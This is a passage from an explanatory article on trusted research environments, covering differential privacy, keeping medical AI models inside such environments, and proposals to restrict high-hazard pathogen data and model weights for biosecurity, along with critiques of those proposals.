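probability of a given result with Anna's data ≤ e^ε × probability of that result without her data

The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including Anna can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. At ε = 5, the maximum factor is about 148. But a smaller ε also requires more noise, which makes it harder to learn rare patterns that a doctor studying a rare disease may need.

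medConfidential would keep the model inside the TRE. It argues that researchers can test a model there and take out only what they learn, for instance that a drug works better for certain patients. Doctors could use such a finding without receiving a file that might contain patients' records. This would work for much research, but a hospital that wanted individual predictions from Delphi-2M would need the model itself. Someone could host it and return only the predictions, which would be the text-only arrangement applied to medicine.

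Models trained on public data avoid most of this difficulty. The developers of AlphaGenome, which predicts how DNA sequences affect gene activity, trained it on human and mouse reference genomes and measurements from public research consortia. They have released its weights, as *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face* explains.

### Research environments for AI training data

Some biosecurity researchers want to use TREs to keep dangerous abilities out of AI models, which is a different purpose from protecting participants. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the proposal would leave most biological data open and treat a narrow, high-risk part like sensitive health records.

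Bloomfield and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the *Science* article, give the details in their paper on pathogen data. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 4 includes experiments showing which changes make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, more severe or better at evading immunity.

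Researchers would analyse the most dangerous data on isolated machines in a TRE. They could train models there but not export the raw weights of any model trained on high-hazard data. Keeping the data on a platform would therefore mean keeping those models there too.

Evidence from Evo 2 supports the idea that training data matter. Some of the paper's contributors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting such viruses, including variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that restricting the data needed for this kind of retraining could make it safer to publish weights. Keeping a small amount of data in a TRE might then give researchers access to more open models.

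This argument has two weaknesses. First, the proposed controls apply to newly created data, so they would not remove the viral sequences that anyone can already download. Second, some models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will spread or survive, so they don't need the experimental data that the highest levels are meant to protect. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to revise the framework if models can generalise well from sequences.

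Their evidence that TREs work also needs a qualification. They cite TREs working at scale, including OpenSAFELY, SAIL and DNAnexus, and list independent output checking among the principles such environments follow. Two months after the paper appeared, DNAnexus had to shut down UK Biobank's platform, which had no such check. The company also supplies other customers, so the paper may not be referring to that platform. Either way, a pathogen platform would need stronger controls than UK Biobank had, since a single leaked file could be enough to train a dangerous model elsewhere. It would probably also have far fewer users, so it would be practical for staff to check every file by hand.

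Choosing those users fairly will be difficult. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is planning controlled access to an AI system for pandemic preparedness. It wants clear criteria, set in advance, so that responsible researchers anywhere can use the data and tools they need. It discussed the problem at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, held with the World Health Organization's African office.

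Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because rapid sharing could save lives. The custodian could restore the restrictions afterwards, but researchers who had downloaded the data during the outbreak would still have their copies.
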